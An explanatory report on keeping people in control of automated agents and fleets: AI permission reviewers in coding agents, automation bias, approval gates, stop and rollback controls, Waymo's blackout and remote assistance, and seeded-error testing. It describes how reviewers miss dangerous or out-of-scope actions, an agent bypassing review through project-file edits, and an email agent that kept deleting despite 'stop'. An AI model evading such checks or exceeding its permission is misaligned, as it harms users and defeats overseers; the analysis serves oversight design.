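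The planted commands were obviously dangerous, but an agent's own mistakes usually look like sensible ways to finish the job. The experiment therefore can't show whether an automated reviewer tends to miss the same problems as the agent it checks.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

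### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can usually inspect and reverse them later. Everything else goes to a separate AI model, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second reasons through the case before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together stopped 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also let through a somewhat larger share of dangerous actions.

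The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of earlier actions because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. But this means the reviewer can lack information it needs to judge an action. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't look up whose job that is.

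When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, control returns to the user. If no user is present, the program ends the session instead.

Sending every blocked action to a person could lead people to approve by habit again, because most of the blocks may be false alarms. Suppose a product takes a million actions a day, one in 10,000 of them is dangerous, and the automated reviewer blocks 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the rest. It would block about 89 dangerous actions and 4,000 harmless ones a day, so people checking them would find a real danger in about one of every 46 cases.

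Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In late October it began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps too, which brought it to people who aren't programmers. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while sessions launched by scripts still started with manual approval.

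### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found that auto mode performs much worse on ambiguous tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it that April with 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the limits vague. Most of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change got through. More than a third of all changes never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing project files.

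In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explained this by running the same kind of task on Claude Code and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. All three reviewers approved most of the out-of-scope actions, but 132 of the 143 such actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked for the deletion of old files from certain experiments. The benchmark's answer key allowed the deletion of only the user's own files, but nobody had told the reviewer about that limit.

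Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating whose files, which environment and which part of the software the agent could touch. With this sentence, the reviewers stopped most of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A more powerful reviewing model didn't reliably help. In the one product where it seemed to help, the model had refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and the software counted each refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

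The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most real instructions. Even so, a company would probably gain more from writing down what its agent may do than from buying a better reviewer. The company also has to make the reviewer follow those limits. Codex's reviewer sometimes approved an action even after recognising that the user hadn't authorised it, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

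Another weakness is that a command's text may not reveal its effects. The same instruction to clear away old build files can delete only those files in one project and the entire source code in another, because the instruction's definition varies by project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated environment and then judges what changed. If it blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state. In the researchers' own tests, this led to fewer harmful outcomes than six existing systems did. The reviewer can't test a bank transfer or an email this way, because those take effect outside the isolated environment.

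None of these tests establishes whether a reviewer is more likely to miss mistakes made by a similar model. Qwen Code used the same model as agent and reviewer, while Codex used different ones, and Qwen Code's reviewer missed a somewhat smaller share of its agent's mistakes. But each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so the comparison isn't fair. A company could test this directly by giving the same set of its agent's real mistakes to two reviewers, one related to the agent and one not.

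### Why people approve what they should refuse

The testers' poor results fit decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking for oneself. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews this research. People fail to act when the system raises no alarm, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Experts do this too, and the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

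People who override a machine often make things worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased detention rates. Judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. In some experiments, explaining a machine's recommendations made people trust the wrong ones more.

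A recent experiment suggests that how a system asks for approval matters, though perhaps less than designers hope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

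| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Approve only what an automated reviewer flags | 10 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the reviewer had flagged all seven unwanted actions and only three legitimate ones. A prompt in this group was therefore much more likely to concern an unwanted action than one in the first group, yet people refused no more of them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concluded from simulations that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Yan's result suggests that even this may not be enough, although 18 actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so the filter had little to relieve.

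People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision for later. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions. The group may have differed from the others from the start, because Yan recruited some of its members later and without random assignment.

These participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. The plain-language prompts and short session may explain this, but the actions were also quite different. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that approved everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Approval may also reflect habit or a deadline more than trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues from a study of software practitioners. A designer shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission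 to stop asking.

That study recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. For a disputed refund, an employee would read the claim and the courier's record, then enter an amount before seeing the agent's figure. An employee who has to enter an amount can't get through the case without looking at it, but this takes longer than clicking "approve", so a company could do it only for a small share of cases.

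### The case for keeping people in the decision

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case against leaving approval to machines, which a designer might otherwise do because people check so badly. It compares the benefits and risks of AI agents at five levels of autonomy and finds that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as users give up control. Individually harmless steps can combine into something harmful, and early errors carry over into later steps. An agent that can write and run its own code without fixed limits might also get around the restrictions people have set.

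In 1980, American warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing the report with other warning systems, whereas an automated response might have started a war.

The human decision in this example helped because the staff had a separate source of evidence and knew the consequences of a mistake. A programmer who sees one line of code and an "allow" button has neither. Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems, in which people set the boundaries and can still say no, but they don't ask for a person to approve every action. Their argument is based on an analysis of values and product descriptions, not on measured harm, so it supports keeping the power to say no but doesn't show where in the process that power works best.

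Green objects to what happens when an organisation relies on a human check that doesn't work. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assumed people could oversee the algorithms effectively, though most of the evidence suggests they can't. Such policies can make matters worse by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and by moving the blame from the leaders who chose it to the front-line staff who sign off its decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but still allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion.

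Green doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms, and would require an agency to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human check on it, with evidence that the check works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. If an algorithm needs constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

The two arguments are compatible. Robodebt did great damage after the government removed the compliance officers, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' argument. But those officers had protected people because they obtained actual pay records. If the government had kept them only to approve the averaged figures, the debts would still have been unlawful, and the scheme would have looked more careful than it was. A company can apply Green's test by not counting a human check as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors the check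 catches.

### A rule for sorting actions

Whether an action needs approval depends first on what happens if it is wrong. If staff would notice and undo it before it did real harm, the system can act without approval, as long as staff check a sample of its actions and can interrupt it. If they can undo it only for a limited time, a veto window is enough, provided someone competent can read every notice. Actions that nobody can undo need approval beforehand unless the stakes are trivial. Reversible actions with high stakes, such as disconnecting a phone line, also need approval beforehand.

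For each gate, the designer then chooses the person or program that caught the most errors of that kind in a test with planted mistakes. The remaining loss is the number of actions × the share that are wrong × the share of errors the reviewer misses × the average cost of an error. Suppose the refund agent proposes 200 large refunds a day, and 1% are wrong, costing an average of $2,000 each. A reviewer who misses 40% of the errors lets through $1,600 in losses a day, and one who misses 20% lets through $800. If even the best available reviewer leaves more risk than the company can accept, the agent shouldn't be allowed to take that action at all.

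For the refund company, the rule might give these results:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Stakes | Who approves | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer where a parcel is | Yes, with a correction | Low | Nobody; staff check a sample | The message goes out |
| Send a replacement | Until the van leaves | Low | Warehouse staff can veto it | It ships |
| Refund $40 | Rarely worth trying | Low, unless many go wrong together | Automated reviewer, up to a daily total | The payment waits |
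| Refund $2,000 | Perhaps | Moderate | An employee who has checked the courier's record | The payment waits, then goes to a manager |
| Close an account for fraud | The account, but not missed orders | High for the customer | A trained fraud investigator | The account stays open, with refunds on hold |
| Change the refund rules | The rules, but not payments already made | High, because errors would be correlated | Two people, one of whom didn't propose the change | The old rules stay |

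Some companies already divide the work in a similar way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes engineers who let the automated reviewer handle most coding but approved changes to live systems by hand. Others kept personal control of messages to colleagues.

Waiting can be unsafe when nobody answers a request for approval, which is why the hospital system described earlier can pause an insulin pump without asking. In such cases the designer can let the system take the smallest step that prevents harm and require approval for anything more.

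The company should also revisit each approval gate as results come in. If an employee has approved 300 large refunds in a row, the agent may be reliable, or the employee may have stopped checking them. Even if all 300 approvals were correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, as with the audit samples, and at $2,000 a refund that may be reason enough to keep the gate.

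## Building the means to override, stop and undo

Approval gates let some mistakes through, and many actions never reach one. When something goes wrong, a person may need to change one decision or shut down a whole fleet, and a control designed for one of these jobs usually does the other badly. Designers therefore need to plan five controls separately. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

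| Control | What it needs in order to work | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one decision | The evidence, the authority to replace the result, and a lock so that the system can't change it back | An employee pays a claim that the agent refused |
| Pause one task | A saved state, and a fresh check of the facts before the task resumes | The agent holds a claim while the courier looks for the parcel |
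| Stop every copy | A complete list of copies, a switch outside all of them, and a safe state | The payment processor rejects payments from every copy of the agent |
| Withdraw a permission | A separate credential for each power, and a check at every use | The agent goes on answering questions but can't pay anyone |
| Undo completed actions | A record of each action and its basis, and a way to reverse it or make up for it | The company pays everyone it refused because of one bad courier file |

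To correct a decision, a person overrides it, replacing the system's decision with their own. The override has to last, but if the agent reconsiders every open claim overnight, it may refuse the same claim again unless the software locks the employee's decision. A correction can also reveal a wider fault. If the agent refused a claim because of a bad courier file, everyone else in that file may need the same correction.

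### A stop that works from outside

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to sort through an overfull inbox and to confirm before acting. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, the agent had done well on a small test inbox. Yue thinks that the real inbox, which was much larger, triggered compaction, in which the program condenses earlier parts of a long session to save space, and that the instruction to ask first was lost as a result.

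The agent began deleting emails quickly. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent and stopped it by ending all its processes. This account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and the extent of the damage is unclear. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, while Yue describes actual deletions.

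Yue's messages failed because they went to the agent. A typed "stop" works only if the model interprets it correctly and acts on it, whereas an operating system can end a program whether or not the program responds. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, holds that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around. The best place for these controls is usually a point that every action has to pass through, such as a payment processor or a network connection.

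Withdrawing a permission is another way to stop an agent's actions from outside the program. If Yue had cut off the agent's access to the email account, the deletions would have stopped even with the program still running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends this method for agents that pass work to other agents. If the other agents' credentials derive from the first agent's, cancelling the first agent's credentials cancels them all. The same work describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments and issues new credentials whenever an environment restarts, so the old ones stop working.

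Cancelling an agent's credential stops the agent only when other systems next check the credential. If a payment service accepts each credential for an hour without checking again, the agent can keep paying for up to an hour after the company cancels it. Cancelling the credential also does not recall payments that the bank has already accepted.

### Who may stop the system

An agent can also stop too readily. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had simply changed their display name to match the owner's. The system should check who is giving the order and limit each person's power to what they are responsible for. With robotaxis, a passenger might be able to end their own ride, a fire officer to clear a street, and the operator on duty to halt the fleet.

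Within those limits, nobody should need permission to stop the system. Suppose pausing all refunds for an hour costs the company $500 in staff time and complaints, while a serious fault costs $20,000 an hour. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 2.5%. An operator who has to persuade a manager first will probably wait for much stronger evidence. The company should make clear that it won't punish anyone for a reasonable false alarm. Restarting can require more care, with one person explaining what went wrong and another agreeing that it is safe to continue.

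### Every stop needs a safe state

A safe state is the condition a system falls back to when someone stops it or it can't continue. Suppose a bank transfer takes three seconds to take money from one account and then add it to another. A stop in the middle can leave the money in neither. At 1,000 transfers a minute, about 50 are in progress at any moment. An orderly stop would refuse new transfers, let those 50 finish, and list any that fail so staff can complete or reverse them. If the transfers are faulty, finishing them does more harm, so the operator also needs an immediate stop and a way to sort out the 50 afterwards.

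Engineers call a driverless vehicle's safe state a minimal risk condition. According to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, if one of Aurora's self-driving trucks sends remote staff a request for help and nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

A vehicle can easily stop where it is, but doing so may be dangerous. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues for a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", because a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't is not safe. Traffic can steer around one car stopped at a junction, but 20 may block an ambulance, and a designer who tests the safe state on a single vehicle won't discover this.

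### Limits that act before people can

Some faults do their damage before anyone can stop the system, so it needs limits that work automatically. Suppose the refund agent normally pays about $1.2 million a day and has never paid more than $1.5 million. A daily cap of $1.8 million would rarely delay a genuine refund. If a fault added a zero to every payment, the agent would hit the cap after about 15% of a normal day's refunds and stop paying, even if staff hadn't noticed the fault.

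A cap doesn't stop faults that stay below it. If 4% of payments were wrong, the daily error would be about $48,000, well within normal variation. A cap also has to apply to all copies of a system combined. With a separate $50,000 limit for each copy, 100 copies could pay out $5 million. The payment processor should keep the total, because a faulty agent may also miscount.

Unusual behaviour can also trigger a halt. US stock exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. If it reaches 20%, they close until the next trading day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. Nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified before trading stops, and the pause gives people time to find out what is happening. But people who urgently need to sell can't do so during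 a halt, and investors who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. The refund company could similarly pause payments if they rose to twice the usual rate, and keep them paused until an employee had investigated.

Staged release limits the harm a new version can do. The company might give it 1% of the 50,000 daily claims, or 500, while the old version handles the rest. If the new version gets 4% wrong, it makes 20 mistakes that day instead of 2,000. Checking 100 of its decisions, as in an ordinary audit, should reveal the problem. The company can then roll back to the old version, provided that version still works with current data and, unlike Knight Capital's, is sound. Rolling back doesn't recover money already paid.

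Testing before launch may still miss rare faults. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules that require at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before a company can apply to deploy ordinary cars commercially. Waymo's robotaxis drive more than four million miles a week, or 50,000 miles about every two hours. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would probably not appear in the minimum testing, but would occur about four times a week in a fleet of that size. Companies therefore need to keep expanding in stages after launch. The rules also let the department limit a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather it may drive in.

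### Undoing completed actions

For work with several steps, designers often use a saga, a method Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the system runs those actions in reverse order. For example, a program that has opened an account and put money in it has to take the money out before closing the account. *POLAR* (2026) adapts the idea to AI agents by working out the recovery steps before an action, so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. The recovery steps may still fail if something changes in the meantime.

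*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews research showing that an agent restored from a saved copy can repeat actions that have already taken effect outside the system. Suppose the refund agent saves its state at 13:55, pays 300 customers at 14:00 and crashes a minute later. If staff restore the 13:55 copy, it has no record of the payments and may make them again. A separate log of completed payments prevents this, as does giving each payment a unique reference number so that the payment processor can reject duplicates. Restoring an old copy can also bring back a permission that someone has since withdrawn, so the system should check current permissions first.

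To undo a correlated fault, staff have to find everyone it affected. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that even fewer systems could reverse outside effects such as payments. Many systems don't log which information each decision relied on, so staff can't trace the consequences of a bad record. The refund agent's log includes the courier data behind each decision, so staff can use it to find everyone affected by a fault in that data.

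Correcting the agent's mistakes may still take a lot of work. If it wrongly decides 2,000 claims in a day and each correction takes six minutes, the company's 20 employees would each need ten hours to fix them. Software could make the corrections faster, but it could also spread a new mistake, so it needs its own cap and a gradual rollout.

### How much human help to provide

A system that asks people for help needs enough of them to answer. The basic calculation is:

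**people constantly busy = requests per minute × minutes per request**

If ten requests arrive each minute and each takes five minutes on average, 50 people will be busy on average. A staff of 50 wouldn't be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and idle time in a quiet minute can't be saved for a busy one. When one person handles requests that arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait is about the average time per request multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the person is busy. At an average of five minutes per request, the wait is five minutes if the person is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 80%, and 95 minutes at 95%. Waits are much shorter in larger teams whose members are equally busy, because someone is more likely to be free.

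No team can keep up for long if requests arrive faster than it can answer them. With 60 staff, the team in this example can handle 12 requests a minute. If requests rise from ten a minute to 15, the queue grows by three a minute. After an hour, 180 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 minutes. Even if requests then fall back to ten a minute, the team needs another 90 minutes to clear the queue.

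Extra staff on call can help, but a company can also reduce the need for them. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey published with Interiano's, the robotaxi company Zoox said it monitors how busy its remote staff are. If they are too busy, it can bring in more staff, transfer work to another centre, or make fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of active cars works for a surge from almost any cause, although cars already on the road may still need help.

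### Waymo's San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops. In Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company reports that they successfully crossed more than 7,000 that day. In some cases, though, a car asked a remote employee to confirm that it could cross, and waited for an answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) described how the day went:

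| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals go dark, but the cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

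Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that congestion and other drivers caused some of these stops, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed help. Over 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

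City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo told a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed answers on the hotline. An emergency line needs its own staff so that the fault that blocks a road doesn't also delay the people trying to clear it.

### Could 70 people have coped?

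Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives staffing figures for 17 February 2026, almost two months after the blackout. The company then had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. In ordinary conditions this could be plenty, because staff only answer requests from the cars and don't watch them continuously. Waymo told Markey that the cars resolve the vast majority of these requests themselves before anyone replies.

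Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help, and says only that they get an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, so the next table uses assumptions. In ordinary conditions, each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, or 50 requests a minute in total. In the blackout, the cars make one extra request for each of the 7,000 crossings, all within one hour, which adds about 117 requests a minute.

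| Assumed time per request | Staff busy with ordinary requests | Staff busy with blackout requests | Total, out of about 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8 | 19 | 28 |
| 30 seconds | 25 | 58 | 83 |
| 60 seconds | 50 | 117 | 167 |

Seventy people could have handled even this surge at ten seconds a request, but would have fallen behind at 30 seconds. The real surge was probably smaller than assumed, because the cars crossed dark signals over many hours and asked for help only some of the time. Requests may have taken much longer than usual to answer in crowded, dark junctions, or cars may have asked more than once. Perhaps only some of the staff could help, because Waymo certifies them separately for different kinds of request. Smith suggests that poor sorting of requests could have made the delays worse, since some cars were blocking others and staff may have needed to free them in a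 particular order.

The queue did more harm because some cars stayed where they were while they waited for an answer. According to Waymo's letter, its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. In the blackout the connection still worked, but answers came late. A time limit could cover both cases. If a car had no answer after, say, 30 seconds, it would look for somewhere to pull over, preferably without crossing the junction.

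### What Waymo changed, and what critics wanted

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there need less confirmation. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars receiving this message don't need to contact remote staff at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

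This should work better against another blackout than adding a few staff because it removes most of the requests, but it also removes a human check. The figure of 7,000 crossings counts only successful ones, so it can't show how often the cars' judgement fails. The fix also applies only to dark signals. A flood or an earthquake could cause a surge of different questions, and if the mobile network failed too, the cars' requests and Waymo's message might not get through.

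Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called Waymo's handling of the blackout an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo explained at the hearing that it wanted to get passengers to their destinations, and the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic. Waymo could have refused new rides while finishing existing ones. Waiting also meant that cars recalled during the worst of the blackout might have to cross more dark junctions to get home.

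Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote help. Waymo said in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator's new rules should address. Its representatives were more apologetic at the March hearing, where one admitted that "we did not perform well" in communicating with the city, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. They still declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in emergencies.

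California's April 2026 rules give outsiders more power to intervene. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to manual override systems. Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. But a car stuck behind other traffic can't leave, even after it receives the order.

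### How the companies compare

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies about the staff who remotely help their vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often staff do this, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how many staff a fleet needs. The table combines his office's findings with the companies' letters.

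| Company | If help or the connection fails | Can staff drive remotely? | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Not described in its letter | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Car moves to or stays in a safe position | No | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | Car goes to a safe state | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Not described in its letter | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
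| Waymo | Car finds a place to pull over | No | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Car can pull over by itself | No | At worst 333 |

Waymo also has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

Markey's office is concerned about the delays, and about Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who make up about half its remote workforce and don't need US driving licences. The extra tenth of a second of delay from abroad probably matters little when staff only advise a waiting car, and it is small compared with the minutes that cars waited in the blackout. Delay matters more for remote driving. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that remote driving can become dangerous when the delay reaches 300 milliseconds. Tesla, the only company that allows remote driving in this sense, didn't disclose its delay.

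The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote employee. A car can reject advice to drive into a cyclist it can see, but if it asks a question because it is unsure, it may not recognise a wrong answer. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

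### The freeway ban

In November 2026 California withdrew one of Waymo's permissions and left the others in place. The trouble had begun in April and May, when federal regulators counted 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. In some cases the software had prioritised avoiding another hazard, and in others it hadn't recognised the construction zone properly, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026). It resumed the rides later in the year.

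In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective action, according to a spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, though Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that its cars kept running on ordinary streets. The company said the California incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

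A ban limited to freeways disrupts passengers less than stopping the whole fleet. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes Waymo's claim of an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. If anything like that holds on freeways, even this limited ban may have moved some passengers to more dangerous rides. But an average over all driving gives little information about the risk to someone working in a closed lane. Before the ban ends, Waymo will have to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. One software update has already failed to solve the problem, so the company's word that it has now fixed it shouldn't be enough.

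## Testing the controls, with the whole checklist worked for one product

Most controls sit idle until something goes wrong, so a company can run a system for years without finding out that an alarm reaches nobody or that a reviewer approves everything. It can find out sooner by causing small, harmless failures on purpose.

Suppose a retailer's refund agent decides ten claims a minute, day and night. It refers 5% of them to employees, who spend two minutes on each, and settles the rest. About 1% of its decisions are wrong, at an average cost of $50. The company needs to know whether its employees catch mistakes, how long it takes to stop the agent, what happens when referrals surge, and whether employees could still do the work without it.

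### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone inserts to see whether reviewers or alarms catch it. Many airports test their security screeners this way with threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags the threat learns at once that it was a test. The airport records what share of the planted threats each screener finds. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at many European airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. In the United States, managers check the scores every month, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security*.

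Planted threats may also help screeners find real ones, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when threats appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. The refund agent's errors are as rare as the threats in the 1% condition.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. For some blocks the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, and half or all of these contained a T, depending on the version. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. When students had to look for either a T or an O, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find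 that letter. If a company planted only overpayments, its reviewers might therefore get better at spotting overpayments but no better at spotting wrongful refusals.

Planted errors can also make people too suspicious. Chen and Howe tested them as a substitute for having two people read every breast scan. In the more realistic of their two experiments, which used simulated tumours, people found more tumours but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in their ability to tell scans with tumours from those without. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses led people to flag too much. The refund company should therefore count the sound decisions that reviewers reverse as well as the bad ones they let through.

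Unrealistic fakes can make reviewers look better than they are. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from an airport where screeners caught 88% of them. Of the 600 images, 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scenario. The figure was 65% for images planted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. If screeners recognise some fakes as fakes, the 88% catch rate overstates how well they would do against a real threat.

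Who runs the tests also matters. According to GAO, an outside contractor's tests indicated that the US screening agency's own covert tests had probably overstated its screeners' performance.

The refund company could base its seeds on real mistakes, with new names and dates. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, mentions a plausible one, an agent that doesn't always apply an extended returns policy. The payment processor would block payments on planted claims, so approving one would cost nothing. The agent refers 720 claims a day, so adding one seed for every 50 would give about 100 seeds a week. If reviewers caught 80 of those, their true catch rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. With 13 people sharing the shifts, each would see only about eight seeds a week, so the company should judge individuals over months.

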